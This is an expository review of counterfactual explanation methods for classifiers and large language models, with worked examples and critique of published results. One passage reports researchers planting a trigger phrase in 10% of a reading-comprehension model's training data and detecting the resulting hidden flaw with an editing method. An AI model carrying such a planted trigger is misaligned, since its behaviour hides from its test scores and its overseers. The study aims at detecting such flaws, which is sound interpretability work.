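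Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE can't guarantee that every part of an edit is necessary. One could check by restoring the original words one at a time and rerunning the classifier, as Saifullah and colleagues did with patches of documents. A short edit would need only a few runs. This would remove unnecessary changes, such as the one involving "atheists", but it wouldn't show whether changing some other word would have had a larger effect.

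Valid edits can also differ greatly from each other. For 76 film reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with edits by people that also flipped the classifier's label. The two sets of edits were similar in size, at 17.9% and 14.9% of the words. But on average, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed.

Despite these limits, MiCE can help show what a classifier relies on. In one very positive review, it changed "7/10" to "4/10" and little else, and the label became negative. Among 902 edits that each changed at most 5% of a review, Ross and colleagues found that MiCE replaced numerical ratings far more often than expected from their frequency. The classifier apparently relied heavily on the rating when there was one.

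Ross and colleagues also planted a flaw in a reading-comprehension model. In 10% of its training data, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence with the correct answer. The altered model was as accurate as the original, so its test score didn't reveal the flaw, but 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained most of the phrase. A saliency map can only mark words already in a text, so it couldn't have found the phrase where it didn't occur. The result is encouraging, but if the editor learned from the same altered data, some of these insertions may come from the editor's training rather than the model's flaw. Ross and colleagues don't report how often the phrase appeared in edits for the original model.

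### What the gradient misses

In MiCE, a large gradient means that a tiny change to a word's embedding would have a large effect on the score, which can differ from the effect of replacing the word. The classifier's score may barely change when the embedding of "superb" shifts slightly, yet fall sharply if "awful" replaces it. MiCE would then rank "superb" low and might blank out less relevant words first. HotFlip has the same weakness when it ranks replacements.

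CLOSS is less prone to this error because it runs the classifier on real words before choosing among them. But it never tests words in positions its gradient filter has excluded. It also can't insert or delete tokens, which may explain some of its stranger edits, such as turning "loved this" into "lovedoo" in one review. Pope and Fern suggest that such non-words remove the effect of a positive phrase that CLOSS can't delete.

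### What fluency hides

Most of these methods penalise unnatural text, for good reasons. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of deleting words from "The movie was bad" until only "movie bad" remains. The classifier learned from complete sentences, so its output for the fragment may be a poor guide to how it handles normal reviews. Fluent edits are also easier for people to understand. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, warn that more understandable explanations may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

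CLOSS made one edit for the question task that a fluent editor could miss. The original question asked who the commentators of ESPN Deportes, a Spanish-language sports channel, were for the 2016 Super Bowl. The passage said only that the channel had reached an agreement to broadcast the game, and the classifier correctly labeled it as not answering the question. CLOSS replaced "commentators" with "agreements". The new question makes no sense, but the classifier labeled the passage as answering it.

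An edit in the opposite direction began with the question "When was Luther's last sermon?" and a passage that gave the date. Changing "last" to "new" was enough for the classifier to label the question as no longer answered by the passage. Pope and Fern conclude that the classifier relies heavily on words that appear in both texts. An editor limited to sensible questions could have found this edit, but not the one about "agreements", which is the clearer evidence that a shared word can outweigh the question's meaning.

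## Can gradients explain the answers of large language models?

A text classifier has a fixed set of labels, so a counterfactual succeeds when the label flips. A large language model (LLM) can also classify text, but people mostly use it to write free text, such as a story or an answer. Almost any change to the prompt changes the wording of the response, so a search for counterfactuals first needs a definition of which changes in the response matter. The response can also vary when the prompt stays the same, because an LLM usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes.

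Another obstacle is that the companies behind the most popular commercial LLMs don't release the weights needed to compute a gradient. Even for open models, hardly any published method uses the LLM's own input gradient to change the prompt. Most edit the prompt in some other way and run the model again.

### Deciding what counts as a change

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, explain why an LLM's responses have a particular characteristic, such as negative sentiment or toxic language. A second model, the downstream classifier, scores each response for that characteristic, which gives the response something like a label. Together, the LLM and the classifier form a system that takes a prompt as input and outputs a score.

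A single score isn't enough, because scores vary from run to run. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, some were positive, and the average score was negative. Without "horrible", the average rose above zero, though GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories. So "horrible" explains the result for someone who wants a positive average, but not for someone who wants negative stories to be very rare. The user has to choose the measure and the threshold before the search starts.

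The search then works as follows:

1. Generate several responses to the original prompt and combine their scores, for example by counting the toxic ones. Continue only if the total is above the threshold.
2. Replace one word with an underscore, generate new responses and score them. Do this for every word.
3. If masking a word brings the score below the threshold, return that word as an explanation.
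4. Try combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

This method is close to the word-removal search that Martens and Provost used in 2014. It needs no gradient, so it also works on closed models. For long prompts, it can mask whole sentences instead of words.

In one test, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (1 billion) wrote news stories from headlines. For "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", a classifier labelled 8 of each model's 10 stories right-leaning. Masking "RFK" lowered the number of right-leaning stories to 3 for Llama. For OLMo, masking "Trump" lowered the number to 0, but masking the word "to" also lowered it, to 1.

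That drop is too large to be chance, but the word "to" is hardly a reason for a political slant. OLMo may just write something different when a headline has a gap. The search found an average of 4.8 explanations per headline for OLMo, out of a maximum of five, and nearly all were single words. If masking almost any word changes what OLMo writes, the choice of word explains little.

A follow-up test gives better evidence. Goethals and colleagues identified the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts, then selected 100 new headlines rich in those words. Of the stories OLMo wrote for these headlines, 49.8% were right-leaning, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the figure to 31.4%. These headlines had no gaps, so the words themselves seem to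 matter.

The other tests are less convincing. For toxicity, the search used 100 responses per prompt and a threshold of 5 toxic responses. One prompt had originally produced 6, and if its true rate is 6%, masking a word with no effect would still give a count below 5 about 28% of the time. The words reported for this prompt lowered the count to 0 or 1, which is harder to attribute to chance. In a test on long story prompts, paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations reduced the average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31.

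*CELL your Model* (2024) explained free-text responses by editing the prompt, with T5 filling in the edited parts. In later work, Goethals and colleagues say they believe they were the first to apply counterfactual explanations to full text outputs, but their main addition is how they handle random outputs.

### Should the randomness stay the same?

Suppose an LLM wrote a sad story and someone asks what it would have written if the prompt had not included the word "horrible". One way to answer is to run the prompt without that word many times and look at the range of stories. Another is to run it with the same random numbers that were used to sample the original story, so that only the prompt differs.

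The second approach uses the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token, the sampler adds a random number g to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the t with the largest log p(t) + g(t)

A language model can choose a token by adding a random number to the natural logarithm of each token's probability and taking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. Suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.5 and "red" 0.3, with random numbers of 1.2 and 0.2. The totals are 0.51 and −1.00, so the model writes "blue". If a changed prompt lowers "blue" to 0.3 and raises "red" to 0.6, the same random numbers give totals of about 0.00 and −0.31. The model still writes "blue", although "red" is now twice as likely.

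Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that this preference for the original output suits some purposes but not counterfactual explanations. An explanation needs a small change to the prompt that produces a very different response, and reusing the random numbers makes such responses harder to find. Reusing them also requires access to the sampler, whereas anyone who can use the LLM can run a new prompt several times. By contrast, *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates counterfactual versions of student writing, uses the sampling noise to keep the new text close to the original.

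Beckers's argument is persuasive for finding explanations, but shared random numbers may still help check those explanations, since they can reduce how many runs a comparison needs. Beckers cites work that uses shared random numbers this way to compare LLMs.

### What a gradient could measure

Random sampling doesn't rule out gradients. The model computes a probability for every token, and these probabilities change smoothly with the embeddings of the prompt. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so backpropagation can compute its slope. If c(y) is the classifier's score for a response y to the prompt x, then

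slope of the average score = average of c(y) · slope of log p(y | x)

The average on the right is over responses sampled from the model. This formula doesn't need the classifier's gradient, only its scores.

Suppose an LLM writes a sad story (score −1) with probability 0.8 and a happy one (score +1) with probability 0.2. A small change to an embedding raises the log-probability of the happy story at a rate of 0.8 and lowers the log-probability of the sad one at a rate of 0.2. A happy sample therefore contributes 0.8, and a sad one contributes (−1)(−0.2) = 0.2. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is the true slope of the expected score. With real responses of hundreds of tokens, the contributions vary far more, so a reliable average may require many samples.

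The result still applies to embeddings, so a search would have to turn it into words, which would involve all the difficulties that HotFlip and CLOSS have when applied to classifiers.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also uses an open model's internals, but starts with two given prompts. It keeps the response fixed and compares the probabilities of each next token under the two prompts. A trained module then edits the activations under one prompt so that the probabilities match those under the other. The method avoids the problem of random outputs and may help locate the difference inside the model, but someone has to supply the changed prompt.

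Some methods for improving prompts use "textual gradients", which are written suggestions from an LLM rather than mathematical gradients. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that these methods often improve performance, but that the comparison with gradients doesn't accurately explain how they behave.

### A mask over a knowledge graph

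Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025), in *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, use gradients to change an LLM's input, but the gradients don't come from the LLM. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on facts about biology software. The input is a knowledge graph. Its nodes are tools, files and databases, and its edges record relations such as which tool reads which file. They try to change the model's answer as much as possible by removing a few parts of the graph.

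Each node and edge has a mask m between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). The method uses a relaxation called Gumbel-Sigmoid:

m = sigmoid((log a + g) / τ)

The method learns a, while g is random noise. The temperature τ is 0.15, which pushes most masks close to 0 or 1. If log a + g is 0.3, the mask is 0.88, and if it is −0.3, the mask is 0.12.

The method then adjusts the masks to minimise

S + 400·D + 0.05·H + 10·K + 10·R + 5·M

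| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| S | Sum of the masks, weighted by the type of node or edge |
| D | Difference in wording between the full graph and the masked graph, both written out as text |
| H | How far the masks are from 0 or 1 |
| K | Shortfall in the number of edges needed to connect the tools |
| R | How far the masks of parts that must stay have fallen below 0.5 |
| M | Mismatch between each edge's mask and those of the nodes at its ends |

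The printed formula doesn't fit the aim. Minimising it would favour a small graph whose text resembles the original, because S grows with every part kept and D grows as the texts diverge. D rose during training, so the software presumably gives it the opposite sign. K counts the edges with a mask of at least 0.5, so gradient descent can't use it, for the same reason that it can't use GradCFA's count of changed features.

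A larger problem is that the gradient contains no information about the LLM. It reflects D, which compares word frequencies in the two texts and gives more weight to rarer words. Wang, Chen and Kabir train the masks independently of the LLM, which only receives the finished graph.

They report one case, a sequence of tools for analysing RNA. With the full graph, the fine-tuned model named Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop and Gffcompare. With the masked graph, it named a largely different set, including StringTie and Cufflinks. The overlap (the number of shared tools divided by the number named in either answer) was 0.10. Removing the nodes that received the most attention from the model gave 0.14, so the learned masks had only a small advantage. The masks had also removed Scallop, Samtools and Gffcompare from the prompt, so it isn't surprising that the model named other tools, and this reveals little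 about what it learned from fine-tuning.

### Using important words to guide an LLM

Other methods use a gradient only to find important words, then have an LLM rewrite the text, much as MiCE does. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) first uses ZeroCF, the prompting method mentioned earlier, to write sample counterfactuals. It discards those that fail to flip the label of a BERT classifier. It uses the rest, each paired with its original text, as examples in a longer prompt that also lists the important words in the text to be changed.

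These words influence BERT's output. The LLM then writes the counterfactual and classifies it, so the counterfactual has to flip the LLM's label. As with GYC, the gradient and the final check involve different models.

The table shows the results on news topics for Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM from 2024. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. An edit size of 1 means that the number of word changes equals the length of the text.

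| How BERT's important words were found | Labels flipped | Edit size | Flipped without listing the words | Flipped with half as many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 77.0% | 0.99 | 41.5% | 13.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.0% | 0.33 | 37.5% | 15.5% |
| LIME | 45.0% | 0.35 | 40.7% | 18.0% |
| SHAP | 39.0% | 0.34 | 37.0% | 14.0% |

The plain gradient's apparent lead is misleading because its edits are about three times as large as the others, so the LLM was mostly writing new articles. The words it picked as important were also the least accurate, since deleting them lowered BERT's confidence much less than deleting the words chosen by LIME or SHAP. For the other three methods, listing the important words added only two to five percentage points, while the number of examples made a large difference.

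A newer test suggests that the choice of words matters even less when the LLM can try again. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) explains a BERT classifier by having an LLM edit the text, running BERT on the result, and giving the LLM feedback until the label flips. In one version, the feedback lists the words with the highest gradient-based importance. These are the shares of labels flipped with OLMo 2 (7 billion weights) as the editor. The inference task asks whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence.

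| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, premise edited | Inference, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Most important words | 97.6% | 77.3% | 62.4% | 78.2% |
| Least important words | 96.8% | 75.8% | 59.3% | 76.0% |

Randomly chosen words did slightly better on average than words chosen by gradient. The editors often ignored the list of words and rephrased whole sentences. Across four ways of measuring importance, listing the most important words instead of the least important raised the flip rate by only about 1% but reduced editing by 11%. So importance scores may help keep edits small, but most of the success comes from rerunning the classifier and stopping at the first flip. Without stopping there, later edits sometimes undid a successful one.

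### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Asking an LLM what would have changed its answer is much easier. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested this approach in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* on seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease.

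Each task had only two to four features, and its dataset contained every combination of their values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. Mayne and colleagues ran each model on every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would flip its answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and tested it in a new conversation.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that was much too far from the original input. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but on average they overshot the nearest valid point by 16% of the greatest possible distance for income, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. Asked for a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest one available 46% of the time (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors), which is valid but shows almost nothing about where the model's prediction changes.

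When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were very close to the boundary, but only 15% of the counterfactuals across all models and tasks were the smallest possible, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

A likely reason for these failures is that the models didn't predict their own answers. The researchers found no attempt to do so in 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model. Telling that model to make such predictions raised its share of valid counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%. Randomness doesn't explain the failures, because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income task. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, because o3 always identified the closest of four records in a separate test.

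Training may help language models predict their own behavior better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models that hadn't been trained for the task mostly guessed when asked whether replacing an activation would change an output. Trained models did better, and Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting the effects on itself. However, the task involved replacing activations instead of changing inputs.

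Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found much better results on text. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to flip their own answers by changing film reviews or the premises of inference questions as little as possible. They compared a basic prompt, one that kept the original answer in the same conversation, and one that had the model list the key words before editing. The table shows how often the answers flipped.

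| Model | Reviews: basic | Reviews: same chat | Reviews: key words | Inference: basic | Inference: same chat | Inference: key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama, 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% | 52.8% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 92.0% |
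| Average of all ten | 57.9% | 62.3% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 68.5% | 66.6% |

Model size made the biggest difference, with each doubling associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Listing the key words usually produced smaller edits that better matched the words people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made the explanations less faithful, meaning less likely to flip the answer. Their figures only partly support this. Listing the key words flipped the answer less often than keeping the conversation did, but more often than the basic prompt in 11 of the 20 settings. The three largest Qwen models, however, did worse with the list than with the basic prompt on both tasks.

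The two studies are less contradictory than they seem because their tasks differ. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is an obvious way to change the sentiment of a film review, but a house's description doesn't show the size at which a model's estimate passes $1.5 million. Kalyvas and colleagues also couldn't test every possible edit, so they don't know whether a smaller one would have been enough. All these models are far behind current ones, and the effect of model size suggests that newer models would flip more labels. It is less clear that they would find the smallest change, since Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on their task.

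### Editing images to check an explanation

Running the model again can also test an explanation that isn't a counterfactual. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, do this for models that answer questions about images. They ask the model for an answer and the visual feature behind it. An LLM writes an instruction to change that feature, an image editor carries it out, and the model answers the same question about the new image. For example, if the explanation is that the traffic light is yellow, the editor turns it green.

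Another LLM then judges whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation acknowledges the edit. The score is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Over 120 image-question pairs, the average score ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion weights) to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These scores depend heavily on the LLM that writes the instructions and judges the answers. With the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did both jobs and 0.56 when Qwen3-235B did. Switching the image editor affected the scores much less.

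The test can also penalise a reasonable explanation. Someone with a stethoscope and a white coat still looks like a doctor after the editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones. The model may have used both clues, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the stethoscope was irrelevant. A pass shows that the model responds to the edited feature, but not that this feature was the most important one.

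### When a gradient is worth computing

For a short prompt, repeated runs are probably enough. Gradients are more useful for long prompts. Masking each word of a 500-word prompt once, with ten responses per test, takes 5,000 responses, and testing every pair of words would add 124,750 tests. For an open model, ten responses and ten backward passes would give a rough ranking of all 500 words. Masking each of the top 20 would then take only 200 more responses.

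The ranking would measure the LLM itself, unlike BERT's importance scores or the LLM's own account of its reasons. But it could still miss important words, as MiCE's ranking can. Choosing the replacements by gradient as well would lead to the same problem with nonsensical text as in HotFlip.

An LLM is better than a gradient method at writing the replacements, and it can make changes that are hard to express as a gradient. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used an LLM to change a single concept in a text, such as the ambiance in a restaurant review, while keeping related concepts the same. They then compared the explained model's outputs for the two texts. This method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but a new text's fluency doesn't show that it will change the output. The explained model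 must be run on the new text to find out, and if its responses are random, it must be run several times on both versions.

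## What makes a counterfactual faithful to the model?

A model usually gives the target output for a huge number of inputs, so checking validity doesn't help to choose among them. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with a handwritten 9. They trained a small neural network to recognise digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn the 9 into a 7.

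The 2017 search returned an image that looks almost exactly like the original 9. The search from *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Costabello and colleagues, 2021) returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches a generator's latent code, returned a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so all three agree perfectly with its output. Altmeyer and colleagues call this agreement fidelity, and conclude that it can't show which image explains the network best.

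REVISE's image looks best to a person, but its generator learned what a 7 looks like from the training data, not from the network. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two requirements:

plausible: x′ ~ p(x | y′)

faithful: x′ ~ p_θ(x | y′)

The symbol ~ means "is a draw from". The first distribution describes real inputs of the target class y′, and the second describes what the model with weights θ has learned about that class. The two match only if the model has learned the data well. If most of the images a network has learned to associate with "7" look like noise, a noisy image is the faithful counterfactual. A clean 7 would be misleading because it would make the network look better than it is.

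### How a classifier implies a distribution

A classifier computes the probability of each class for a given image, which is not a distribution over images. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to get one from the other. They define the energy of an input x for a class y as the negative of that class's logit, its score before the conversion to probabilities:

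E(x, y) = −logit of y for x

Inputs with low energy then count as common and inputs with high energy as rare:

p_θ(x | y′) = exp(−E(x, y′)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. If the logit for "seven" is 5 for one image and 3 for another, the first image is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the second. This comparison doesn't require Z, which can't be computed in practice because there are too many possible images to sum over.

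Langevin sampling draws inputs from this distribution, also without computing Z. It starts from a random input and repeats this step:

x ← x − (α/2) · ∂E(x, y′)/∂x + √α · r

The gradient moves x towards lower energy, and the random noise r keeps the samples spread out. The number α (alpha) sets the step size. (Altmeyer and colleagues' printed version omits the gradient sign and so subtracts the energy itself, which must be a misprint.)

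Suppose an input is a single number x and the target's logit is −(x − 3)²/2. The implied distribution is a bell curve centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 1. If the sampler starts at 0 and α is 0.2, the gradient adds 0.3 in the first step and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.45. After many steps, the samples are scattered around 3 with a standard deviation of roughly 1. Without the noise, they would all end up at exactly 3.

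### Looking for inputs with low uncertainty

Schut and colleagues wanted realistic counterfactuals without training a surrogate such as an autoencoder, so they used the classifier's own uncertainty, which they divide into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it should be high for inputs unlike anything in the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, for example when a digit could be either a 4 or a 9.

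The method trains an ensemble of networks on the same data to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. For a strange scribble, one network might give "four" a probability of 99% and another 1%. For a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, each might give 50%. The average is 50% in both cases. It can approach 100% only if nearly all the networks give "four" a high probability, which requires both kinds of uncertainty to be low.

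A separate uncertainty penalty is therefore unnecessary. Schut and colleagues prove that an input with the lowest possible classification loss also has the lowest possible predictive entropy, a measure that combines both uncertainties. Their search works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss, averaged over the networks.
2. Find the feature with the largest gradient and change it by a fixed amount.
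3. Repeat until the average probability of the target passes a threshold, or the steps run out.

The search changes one feature at a time, which keeps the number of changed features small, and a cap limits how often it can change the same feature. The search has no distance term.

They compared the search with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and with the adversarial attack they adapted. They used the realism ratio from the prototype paper, where a lower score is better.

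| Method | Digits | Breast cancer | Boston house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-based search | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Prototype method | 1.12 | 2.81 | 2.55 |
| Adversarial attack | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.50 |

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype method did worse on the breast cancer dataset in their tests than in the original paper, which makes their result there less impressive. The new search also made changes about twice as large as the prototype method's on both tabular datasets, but somewhat smaller changes on digits. Adding networks to the ensemble helped until there were about ten. Adversarial training made the digits more realistic but required larger changes.

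The proof shows that high confidence implies low entropy, but not that networks are confident only about realistic inputs. Networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. With a single ordinary network, as in the example of the 9, there is no disagreement to detect, which probably explains why that result looked adversarial. The search can also fail to reach the target. In *Clarity* (2022), an attempt to turn a 5 into a 1 had not converged after 500 steps.

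A later method, in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), raises the target's probability and lowers epistemic uncertainty until that probability reaches 0.5, then starts lowering aleatoric uncertainty too. It adds up the uncertainty over a small region around the candidate, which should make the search less likely to settle on an isolated adversarial point.

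### Adding energy to the search

Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo, combines energy with a different measure of uncertainty. It minimises

loss(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′, y′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the usual ones for validity and distance. The third is the candidate's energy, and the fourth, Ω (omega), penalises uncertainty.

The classification loss and the energy term both favour a high logit for the target, but the classification loss depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the only classes are "seven" and "nine". If their logits are 2 and −3, the probability of "seven" is 99.3%. Logits of 12 and 7 give the same probability, but the energy falls from −2 to −12. A search can therefore reduce the classification loss just by removing evidence for a 9, whereas the energy falls only when the logit for "seven" rises.

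The search computes the candidate's energy directly, so it doesn't require Langevin sampling. Altmeyer and colleagues use the samples only afterwards, to evaluate the counterfactual. They run each search until its gradient is close to zero, instead of stopping when the predicted class changes, because inputs near the boundary tend to be ambiguous. However, the energy may have no lowest value, and they found that ECCCo sometimes overshoots.

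The last term uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. It starts with labeled examples that weren't used for training. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. For an error rate of 10%, the method chooses a value q so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it.

If q is 0.6, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.4. An input with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one label, while an input with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both. Larger sets indicate greater uncertainty. ECCCo can compute these sets from a single network, so it doesn't need an ensemble.

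A count of labels has no useful gradient, so ECCCo uses a smooth approximation. Each label with a score of s counts as sigmoid((q − s)/T), and a smaller T pushes this value closer to 0 or 1. The penalty Ω is the total of these values minus an allowance of 0 or 1, with a minimum of zero. With a T of 0.1 and an allowance of 1, the ambiguous input above has a total of 1.44 and a penalty of 0.44, while the clear input has a penalty of 0.04.

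This penalty moves the search away from the boundary, but it doesn't exclude adversarial examples, because an invisible change that gives the target a probability of 99.9% also produces a prediction set with one label. Conformal prediction's guarantee about its error rate applies to new inputs that resemble the held-out examples, not to inputs that a search has constructed.

Altmeyer and colleagues also tested ECCCo+, which searches along the directions in which the training data vary most. This restricts the search to more typical inputs, though much less strictly than a generator does.

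### How faithful were the counterfactuals?

Altmeyer and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the counterfactual's average distance to Langevin samples drawn for the target class, and implausibility as its average distance to real examples of that class. Lower values are better for both measures.

They used two types of ensemble. One consisted of ordinary networks, and the other of joint energy models, which Grathwohl and colleagues had introduced. A joint energy model learns to classify, but its training also lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. These are the results for California Housing, a dataset of house prices:

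| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Energy-trained: unfaithfulness | Energy-trained: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without Ω | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without energy | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Schut and colleagues | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
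| 2017 search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 9% closer to the model's samples than those of the 2017 search, but 72% farther from the real data. Altmeyer and colleagues see these counterfactuals as correctly describing an ensemble that has learned the data badly. For the energy-trained ensemble, ECCCo did better than the 2017 search on both measures. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo's counterfactuals are plausible if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations.

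The table supports a weaker version of this claim. ECCCo's implausibility fell sharply when the model represented the data better. But REVISE was just as faithful as ECCCo for that model, and slightly more plausible. REVISE's generator seems to do little harm when what the model has learned largely matches the data. The two methods differ most for the ordinary ensemble, and most classifiers in use are ordinary.

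Nearly all of ECCCo's advantage comes from the energy term, since removing Ω changes the scores by no more than 0.01. But energy training lowered accuracy on handwritten digits, from 95% for an ordinary network to 84% for a single energy-trained one. On California Housing, the difference was only two percentage points.

The results for digits are much less clear. Altmeyer and colleagues measured distance with structural dissimilarity, which compares patterns of brightness and contrast instead of individual pixels. For a simple network, ECCCo had an unfaithfulness of 0.243, against 0.247 for the 2017 search and 0.248 for REVISE. The averages hardly varied between runs, so these differences are probably real, but they are only about 2%. ECCCo had the worst implausibility, at 0.420, against 0.344 for the 2017 search and 0.301 for REVISE. For a more accurate image network, ECCCo and REVISE tied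 on unfaithfulness at 0.248, and the 2017 search scored 0.249.

ECCCo wasn't always the most faithful either. On an artificial dataset of concentric circles, with a single energy-trained network, its unfaithfulness was 0.69, compared with 0.49 for Schut and colleagues' method and 0.32 for REVISE. However, only 47% of REVISE's counterfactuals and 53% of ECCCo's were valid.

### Does an ordinary classifier have a distribution to be faithful to?

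Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the classifier's probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues treat this as extra freedom that a classifier can use to learn about its inputs. But ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine this number.

The number added to the logits can also differ from one input to another. Suppose we modify a digit classifier by adding 10 to all its logits whenever an image has a grey square in one corner. This leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged for every image, but it makes a 7 with a grey square about 22,000 times as likely as before, relative to a 7 without one. The original and modified classifiers therefore have different faithful counterfactuals, even though they behave identically.

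This is a serious problem for the definition when the aim is to explain decisions, because a refused applicant is affected only by the output. A developer may still reasonably want to know what the logits represent, since they are part of the model.

Some classifiers don't imply any distribution. In the loan model from the first section, the score rises by 1 for every extra £1,000 of income. If this score is the logit for approval, the energy keeps falling as income rises, so Z is infinite and the Langevin samples drift towards ever higher incomes. Many neural networks behave similarly far from their training data, because their outputs become nearly linear there.

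Tests by Altmeyer and colleagues on two well-separated clusters of points suggest that this matters in practice. On an ordinary network that classified 99% of the points correctly, ECCCo had an unfaithfulness score of 0.17, compared with 0.46 for the 2017 search. But its implausibility score was higher, at 0.31 compared with 0.07, and it moved the points more than twice as far. It probably moved them past the target cluster, where the logit was still rising. On an energy-trained network, ECCCo moved the points slightly less than the 2017 search did and produced more plausible counterfactuals.

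Altmeyer and colleagues would count the first result as a success because it shows that the network models the data poorly. The network does assign these distant points to the target class, but if the logit rises in that direction for almost any ordinary network, the result reveals little about what this one has learned.

### Does the measure test the right thing?

ECCCo minimises the same energy that generates the samples used to evaluate it, so it has an advantage over methods that don't use energy. Altmeyer and colleagues' sampler settings increase this overlap. They use a step size of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the sampler's formula requires a standard deviation of about 1.41 for that step size, which is 141 times as large.

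In the bell-curve example, their settings would take the sampler to within about 0.01 of 3 in a single step and keep it there, although the true distribution has a standard deviation of 1. The samples therefore cluster where the energy is low instead of representing the whole distribution. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the step and the noise separately biases the sampler, but this choice speeds up training. Altmeyer and colleagues call the bias negligible for small steps, but a step of 2 isn't small.

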